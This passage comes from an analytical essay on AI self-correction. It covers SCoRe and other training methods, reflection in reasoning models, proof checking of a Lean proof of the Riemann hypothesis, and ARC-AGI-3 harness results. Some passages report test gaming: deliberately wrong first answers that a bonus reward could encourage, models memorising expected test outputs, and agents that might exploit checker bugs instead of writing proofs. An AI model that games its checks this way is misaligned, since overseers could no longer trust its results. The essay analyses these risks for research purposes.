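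Copies of one model reviewing each other's work may have the same problem. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a simple vote among separate answers to the same mathematics problems. Accuracy was 76.7% for a single answer, 83.0% for a debate with nine responses and 88.2% for a vote among nine. The copies' criticism of one another therefore gave no benefit beyond that of voting. Voting also has a limit, since it cannot correct a mistake that most of the copies make.

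Independent evidence can reveal errors that a model's own checks miss because they rely on the same mistaken information. If a model has wrong information about how a motor works, its diagnosis of a fault may pass its own checks many times, but the new fuse will still blow, which shows that the diagnosis was wrong.

### Knowing when not to answer

An agent that notices a likely error but cannot repair it can still decline to answer or ask for help. Suppose a hypothetical model is right 80% of the time, flags half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and gains nothing by revising the flagged answers. If it withheld them instead, it would answer 82% of the questions and be right on 88% of those. Withholding can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, though the model would withhold some right answers.

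Whether a model should withhold an answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. On a test that counts only right answers, guessing always gives a higher expected score than not answering.

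*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual knowledge test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well models choose between answering a question and declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, which include refusals and partly right answers. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. When GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than a refusal or a partly right answer.

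The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A low rate does not require much knowledge. The very small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

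Developers can change this behavior quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The newer model therefore improved on this test mainly by declining to answer more often. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November does not necessarily mean that this progress reversed.

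## Training and outside checks that improve self-correction

Developers can train a model to revise its answers as well as to withhold them. The obvious method, training it to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by corrected ones, teaches it surprisingly little on its own.

### Why copying corrections doesn't work

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself by imitation. The model answered a mathematics problem, received an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The instruction was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. The researchers trained one version on the cases in which a wrong answer became right, and another on wrong answers they had paired with right ones to the same problem. They repeated both experiments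 with added examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table gives results on 500 test problems, including those for SCoRe, the method they developed instead.

| Training | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
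| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems. Training only on successful revisions made the model change more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, probably because every example began with a mistake. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged prevented most of the changes from right to wrong, but the model trained on pairs then corrected no wrong answers.

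One of the two causes Kumar and colleagues identify is that the examples contain the mistakes of an earlier version of the model. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, so it is trained to correct errors it no longer makes. In a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on pairs did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs by PaLM 2, an older model (59.8% against 60.6%). But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

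The other cause is that a model can imitate the examples fairly well by repeating its first answer with little or no change. The researchers measured how much the text changed between attempts and found that the imitation-trained models often changed nothing.

### SCoRe, step by step

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so the model practices on its current mistakes. Reinforcement learning alone does not prevent trivial edits, because a model can earn as much reward on the training problems by answering well the first time and repeating its answer. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second did not increase.

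They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first stage, only the model's second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. Since the model cannot gain by giving a better first answer, it has to learn to improve on that answer in its second.

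In the second stage, both answers earn rewards and the second also earns a bonus for progress. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second answer's reward is

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

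With this bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, including the first answer's own reward, while two right answers earn only 2. A model could therefore earn more reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, which the designers did not want. The model apparently did not learn to do this, since its first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

The main result is that review, which had lowered accuracy on mathematics by 11.2 points, instead raised it by 4.4, a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of the improvement came from a fall in the share of right answers that the model spoiled, from 30% to about 2%. The share of wrong answers it repaired rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, repair improved much more, and review raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

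Both stages and the bonus helped. Review of the mathematics answers gained 4.4 points with the full training, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Comparing SCoRe with a model trained only to answer once gives a fairer measure of the value of self-correction. That model got 61.8% right at the first attempt. SCoRe's final answers were 2.6 points better, or 13 problems out of 500, but required a second attempt. SCoRe did better in the comparison with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote added 7.4 points, while using half of those solutions as first attempts and the other half as revisions added 10.5.

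SCoRe dates from 2024 and trained models to make a single revision, but researchers still compare new methods with it, as in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026).

### Reconsidering without an instruction

A model trained with SCoRe revises when instructed to, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, began to reconsider on its own during training. R1-Zero started from a base model, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards came from fixed rules that checked the format of the response and checked the final answer by matching it to a known one or running code.

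The training method, called GRPO, compares several responses to the same problem. A response with reward r gets the score

(r − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

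Training can encourage self-correction without anyone labelling corrections. If responses that recheck a doubtful step are right more often than others, training will make rechecking more common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that R1-Zero's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, and that its developers reported an "aha moment" when it began to revisit what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively".

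Silver and colleagues' work on planted errors suggests that reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit R1-Zero's base model already had, rather than created a new one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers first gave R1 thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning to copy.

### Does the written reconsideration matter?

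A reasoning model may write "wait, let me check" and then repeat what it just said. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that eight models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed that answer, whether it was right or wrong, and final accuracy depended mostly on whether the first answer was right. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

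The 90% figure does not by itself show that reflection is wasted. If a model's first answers are right nine times in ten, even a perfect reviewer will confirm nine in ten of them. The extra reflection on easy problems is better evidence of waste, since those answers need it least, although a model may reflect less on hard problems simply because it has less room left by the time it reaches an answer.

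The count also omits anything the model reconsidered before its first answer. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats reflection on intermediate results as a separate category and does not count a brief expression of confidence as reflection. This division seems better, because a technician who rejects "old fuse" before naming any diagnosis has corrected an error that a comparison of first and final answers would miss.

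Counting words like "wait" doesn't establish whether a model is correcting itself, because some reflections merely approve earlier reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers used a language model to identify these reflections. Most contained a phrase such as "that's correct", but some just repeated an earlier conclusion, which made them harder to detect.

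Training may explain the padding, because rewarding a model for its final answer reinforces everything in a successful response, including a pointless "that's correct" after the work is done. The evidence suggests that much of the reflection after a first answer serves no purpose, but it does not show the same for reflection during the reasoning.

### Training on failed branches

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) include the dead ends that examples of good reasoning usually leave out. Their method, Pyligent, builds on a theory by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua that a learner needs some chance of proposing a correct next step and the ability to return to the last point from which it can still succeed.

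Going back to correct mistakes can greatly reduce the work needed to solve a problem. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If it never goes back, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it notices every wrong step immediately and retries from the step before, it needs about 40 proposed steps on average. In practice, a model often discovers a mistake only several steps later, so it also has to work out how far back to go.

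Pyligent has three phases:

1. The model trains on correct solutions, one step at a time.
2. It generates its own continuations from partial solutions, and a checking program marks the ones that fail.
3. It trains on both the successful and the failed branches. For a failed branch, the model learns to name the step to return to and the reason.

When the model later backtracks, the harness deletes the abandoned branch and inserts a short note about what went wrong. Without the note, the model could repeat the mistake. Exploration in the middle phase begins near the end of correct solutions, where little work remains, and gradually moves toward the start.

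Beresnev and colleagues compared this with training on correct solutions alone. In the graph task, the model must find a route to a goal but is shown only the exits from its current position. The Sudoku grids are 4×4, and the Blocksworld problems have 3 to 12 blocks.

| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed branches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
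| Sudoku, hardest level | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The graph result is the clearest because nobody can solve that task reliably without going back to an earlier choice. The trained model went back about twice per problem, and 48% of the time it returned to exactly the choice that had caused the failure.

In Blocksworld the reason for the gain is less clear. The method solved nearly 700 tasks that training on correct solutions had not, but going back helped with only a little over 11% of these. The rest of the improvement must have come from better forward steps, perhaps because the model had seen many more positions during exploration. (The abstract puts the Blocksworld gain at 13 points, though the reported scores differ by 21.)

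Going back to an earlier step also doesn't help unless the model can then find a better path. Before any training, the same model went back about 114 times per Blocksworld task and solved none. In Sudoku, more training on failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return but usually lowered the number of puzzles it solved. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every task had an exact checker, so the method's value for larger models and for problems without such a checker is unknown.

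### What an outside check adds

Pyligent used its checker mostly during training, but a verifier can also check a system's work while the system is in use. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A plan validator such as VAL, which Beresnev and colleagues used for Blocksworld, checks a plan one action at a time, and a proof checker checks a mathematical argument one step at a time. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

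With a perfect checker, a model that is rarely right can still be useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.01, the chance of at least one correct answer is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Without the checker, someone would have to find the right answer among the 100 attempts. A model that can use the checker's error messages may need far fewer attempts, since it can repair the step that failed and keep the rest.

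Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of what such a loop involves. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Suppose a model states this in Lean for all natural numbers and tries to prove it. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean will reject every proof the model proposes. Lean detects each failure, but to get any further the model has to work out that the statement itself is at fault and restrict it to positive numbers.

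### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, that also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

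A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of the checkers Rubinstein ran went through 1,484,729 declarations, the definitions and theorems on which the result depends.

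No known model could reliably produce an argument of this size without checks. To have a 50% chance of writing a million declarations without a mistake, a model would need an error rate below about one in 1.4 million declarations. With a checker, mistakes along the way do no lasting harm, because the checker keeps faulty pieces out of the finished proof, and sound pieces stay sound while work continues on the others.

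The same protection makes revision safe. On 25 November, five days after the original proof's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Anyone making such a rewrite can try a shorter argument, run the checker, and repair the argument or restore the old one if it fails. Kumar and colleagues had to train their model not to spoil right answers, whereas here the checker rejects a spoiled proof. Rubinstein reports that the short version passed all its checks, including those of six independent or official checking programs.

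The certificate shows that no errors remain, but it doesn't show who found and corrected them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement that he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the result does not show that AGI has arrived, since a gifted mathematician had to guide the work for months. That is a fair reading of this case, but his further claim that current AI could not have done it alone is a guess. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), although none of those was a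 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a check can miss

Mowshowitz also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the benefit will depend largely on how well people can specify what they want to test.

Even in mathematics this can be hard. Xena reports that OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily be misled. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because its statement was short and already vetted. By contrast, a formal proof of the classification of finite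 simple groups by the company Axiom relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

The checker can also have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether each proof is accepted. Some feared that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to, but he built a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the Riemann proof passed that checker too.

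Most software tests are far weaker than a proof checker. A program can pass three tests by storing the three expected answers. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and also a fraction e of wrong ones. If an attempt is right with probability p, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

With e = 0.01, the test looks reliable, but its value depends on how hard the problem is for the model:

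| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

So a weak check fails most often on the hardest problems, which are the ones people most want checked. More attempts produce more accepted answers but do not make any one of them more likely to be right.

Training against such a test makes the problem worse because e does not stay fixed. Every wrong answer that passes earns the full reward, so the model learns to produce more of the same kind. If storing the expected answers is easier than writing a correct program, a model trained with reinforcement learning will tend to learn to store them. Developers who train on test results therefore need to look for wrong answers that pass, as METR's reviewers do.

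Proof checkers are also not meant to judge some things, including how well a proof explains its result. The Lean code establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why in a form people can follow. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

### Does outside help count?

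One objection is that a system that needs a checker cannot correct itself. If Lean finds every error, the system has found none on its own, and it may miss its errors in tasks that have no such tool. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a capability contortion, because the system uses its strength with tools to compensate for weak judgment.

The usual reply is that people need checks too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using Lean, with AI's help, to verify and improve his own research. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a colleague posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a human mathematician. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. People still consider mathematicians able to correct themselves, and would say the same of a technician who restarts the conveyor to see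 whether a repair has worked.

The reply is convincing, though limited. A checker supplies only part of self-correction. The untrained model that went back 114 times per task shows that detecting failures may achieve little if the model can't produce something better. Turning a rejected proof into a valid one is a real ability, and a definition of AGI that didn't count it couldn't count it in most working scientists either.

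People also invent checks and notice when a check is measuring the wrong thing. Many people built Lean and Mathlib over many years, and Claude could use them because someone had already settled what a correct proof is. The technician has to decide how long the conveyor must run before the repair counts as a success. A system that can correct itself only after someone else has decided what counts as success has a narrower ability than the technician, however well it performs once the test exists.

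## All three abilities in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so the player has to work out what counts as success.

The foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn "as efficiently as a human can". Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four things the games test: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Players learn the rules by acting and watching the effects, which takes causal reasoning. The paper counts changing course after a surprise as part of execution. CausaLab and ACED test causal discovery, and Blocksworld tests planning with known rules, but these games require causal discovery, planning and self-correction together.

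The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", and they try to keep the games from resembling existing ones. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 private ones and keeps another 55 for its annual competition.

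### One game, turn by turn

In the public game cd82, the player controls a container of paint, and the top-left corner of the screen shows a pattern. The aim is to copy the pattern, but nobody tells the player this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth and sixth turns. The table starts with those observations, then shows what a successful player might do next.

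| Turn | What the player does | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Tries the keys and finds one that turns the container | Causal reasoning |
| 5–6 | Finds another key that dips or pours paint | Causal reasoning |
| 7–8 | Turns the container, uses the paint key again and sees the paint land on a different side | Causal reasoning |
| Before turn 9 | Guesses that the aim is to copy the pattern, and works out which way the container must face each time | Goal-setting and planning |
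| 9 onward | Carries out the plan and compares the result with the pattern | Execution |
| After a mismatch | Decides whether the rule, the goal or the plan was wrong, and tests a new idea | Self-correction |

Opus 4.7 identified that one key turned the container and the other applied paint, but it did not infer that turning the container first would control where the paint went. It scored 0% on the game, cd82. Eight of the 11 people who tried it finished all six levels.

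### Scoring by number of actions

The human baseline comes from members of the public whom the foundation paid to attend 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is h and an AI agent takes a actions, the agent's score for the level is

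(h / a)²

with a cap of 115%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and an agent completes four of them:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

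The weighted average is 7.06 / 15, or 47%. ARC Prize also caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, so this agent could not have scored above 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it played.

Only moves count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without losing points. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error, which the foundation had reason to discourage. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that random search could beat a few of the games in a 2025 trial version.

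The foundation's claim that humans score 100% means that people can solve every game, not that most people do. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games, which are easier than the private ones. An AI system that scores 100% has therefore done much better than the average tester.

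### Why the first models failed

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that completes only the introductory level of a six-level game, in as many actions as the human baseline, earns 1/21, or about 4.8%, for that game. These models must have failed most of the introductory levels or used far more actions than people did.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better in spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 replays of their games and found three common failures. The most frequent was the one in cd82, where a model identified what an action did but didn't turn that into a rule it could use.

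Another failure was mistaking an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing things that matter only in Breakout.

Models also won levels without understanding why. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won by acting on this belief, and winning reinforced it. The next level required the real rule, which involves matching shapes and pushing, and Opus never recovered.

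The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right one but did not stick with it. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### What the harness was throwing away

The harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's drifting. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and its short notes on them, but without its earlier reasoning it had to interpret the game afresh at each turn.

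The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 42 screens. The messages showing an agent's first experiments were therefore gone by its hundredth move.

OpenAI changed two settings, one that kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and another, called compaction, that summarized old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level with the official harness.

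The foundation now reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses a company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. The table shows results on the private games. The later standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the rest come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

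| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*Results* does not name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the figure is too far above the model's score with the standard harness to have come from it. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and admits that The Next Web's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large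 rise for two months.

Progress has also been uneven. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored about 10% in September. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games.

### Rules and plans in shorthand

With the standard harness, Astra had to use notes to pass on what it had learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that it invented a compact notation for this. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that change the length and direction of colored parts. One note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", records where to click for each operation. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of parts 8 and 10 in a fixed order.

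The first note is part of a world model because it records which action has which effect. The second is a plan that uses this model. Keeping them separate lets the agent replace a failed plan without relearning the controls. The notes are also better evidence of a model than most, because anyone who knows the game can check whether they are true.

The foundation also let Astra write and run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would move. It also wrote a program to check for errors by comparing its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not write programs or even take notes.

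With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, although the foundation had expected even an AI system able to solve the games to need more exploration than people do. The run that produced these figures cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore meets the "as efficiently as a human" part of the foundation's definition if efficiency is measured by how much experience a player needs, but not if it is measured in money.

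### Does memory belong to the ability?

The same model can score 30 or 40 points higher with one harness than with the other, so it matters which score measures its ability. Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort help explain the difference.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
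| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. With the standard harness, low effort scored half as much as the "none" setting. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness can carry forward, while a model that reasons privately loses that reasoning after each move. Lost reasoning can't fully explain the Provider Adapter's advantage, though, because the adapter still added more than 60 points at the "none" setting, where there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

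The foundation has good reason to distrust some harnesses. In one test, a harness that researchers built using a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a harness may contain its designers' solution to a particular kind of puzzle. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes the exchange).

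The Provider Adapter passes this test, since it gives the model no information about the games. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move, and had only a partial record and some notes, would probably do badly at cd82 even if their causal reasoning were just as good. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the better measure of the three abilities.

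The standard harness measures a different useful skill, deciding what to write down, which an agent needs when its work outlasts its memory. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The models' ranking depends on the skill measured. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by about two with the Provider Adapter. Burnell and colleagues evaluate the whole system, so built-in memory would count toward their result. Hendrycks and colleagues score memory separately, so weak memory would not lower the planning score.

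An agent can also keep its memory in ordinary files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs a freely available model without internet access. It tests its ideas in short batches of moves and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so good notes alone would not have been enough. This harness was also made for the benchmark, unlike the Provider Adapter.

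### Learning to play, or training for the test

Keeping the private games secret prevents models from memorizing solutions, but developers can still train on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own code for colors, which the prompt had not mentioned.

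Claude Opus 5's results raised the same suspicion in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a weak result on one game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

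Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole, so its gains were not confined to one benchmark. Later models may have had more training of this kind, but it is impossible to tell from their scores alone how much it helped. The foundation wants to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, and a model's score becomes a worse measure of this the more similar games the model has seen. Such training is not necessarily cheating, since a person who has played hundreds of puzzle games also learns a new one faster.

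### The limits of the games and the charge of moving goalposts

The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It says ARC-AGI-3 is narrow in scope and format, has deterministic rules and fixed goals, and does not represent the complexity of the real world. Deterministic rules make experiments much easier, because one trial shows what a key does in a given situation. The player also learns at once when a level is complete, unlike a technician after a repair. Astra was nearly perfect at the games but passed only 43% of the ACED investigations, where the cause may be hidden.

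Scores went from below 1% to 100% in eight months, and the foundation still says AGI has not arrived. In response to the objection that this moves the goalposts, the foundation says it stated at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its technical paper calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". This reply is sound as far as it goes. If AGI must be able to do whatever people can, a system that fails a test people pass is not AGI, but a system that passes may still fall short elsewhere.

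However, the foundation put a lot of weight on the low scores. When it published its human results, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The games no longer support that conclusion, so anyone who still holds it needs other evidence.

*momom2's shortform* criticizes the scoring instead, accusing the foundation of choosing measures that guarantee high human scores and punish AI systems for being slightly worse than people. The criticism of the human scores is fair, because the baseline ignores everyone who failed a level. François Chollet defended the formula on Hacker News, saying that it is a standard one from robotics and is meant to discount brute force. He also noted that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed. The foundation has since made the scoring more lenient by changing the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median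 player, which slightly raised scores for both people and AI systems.

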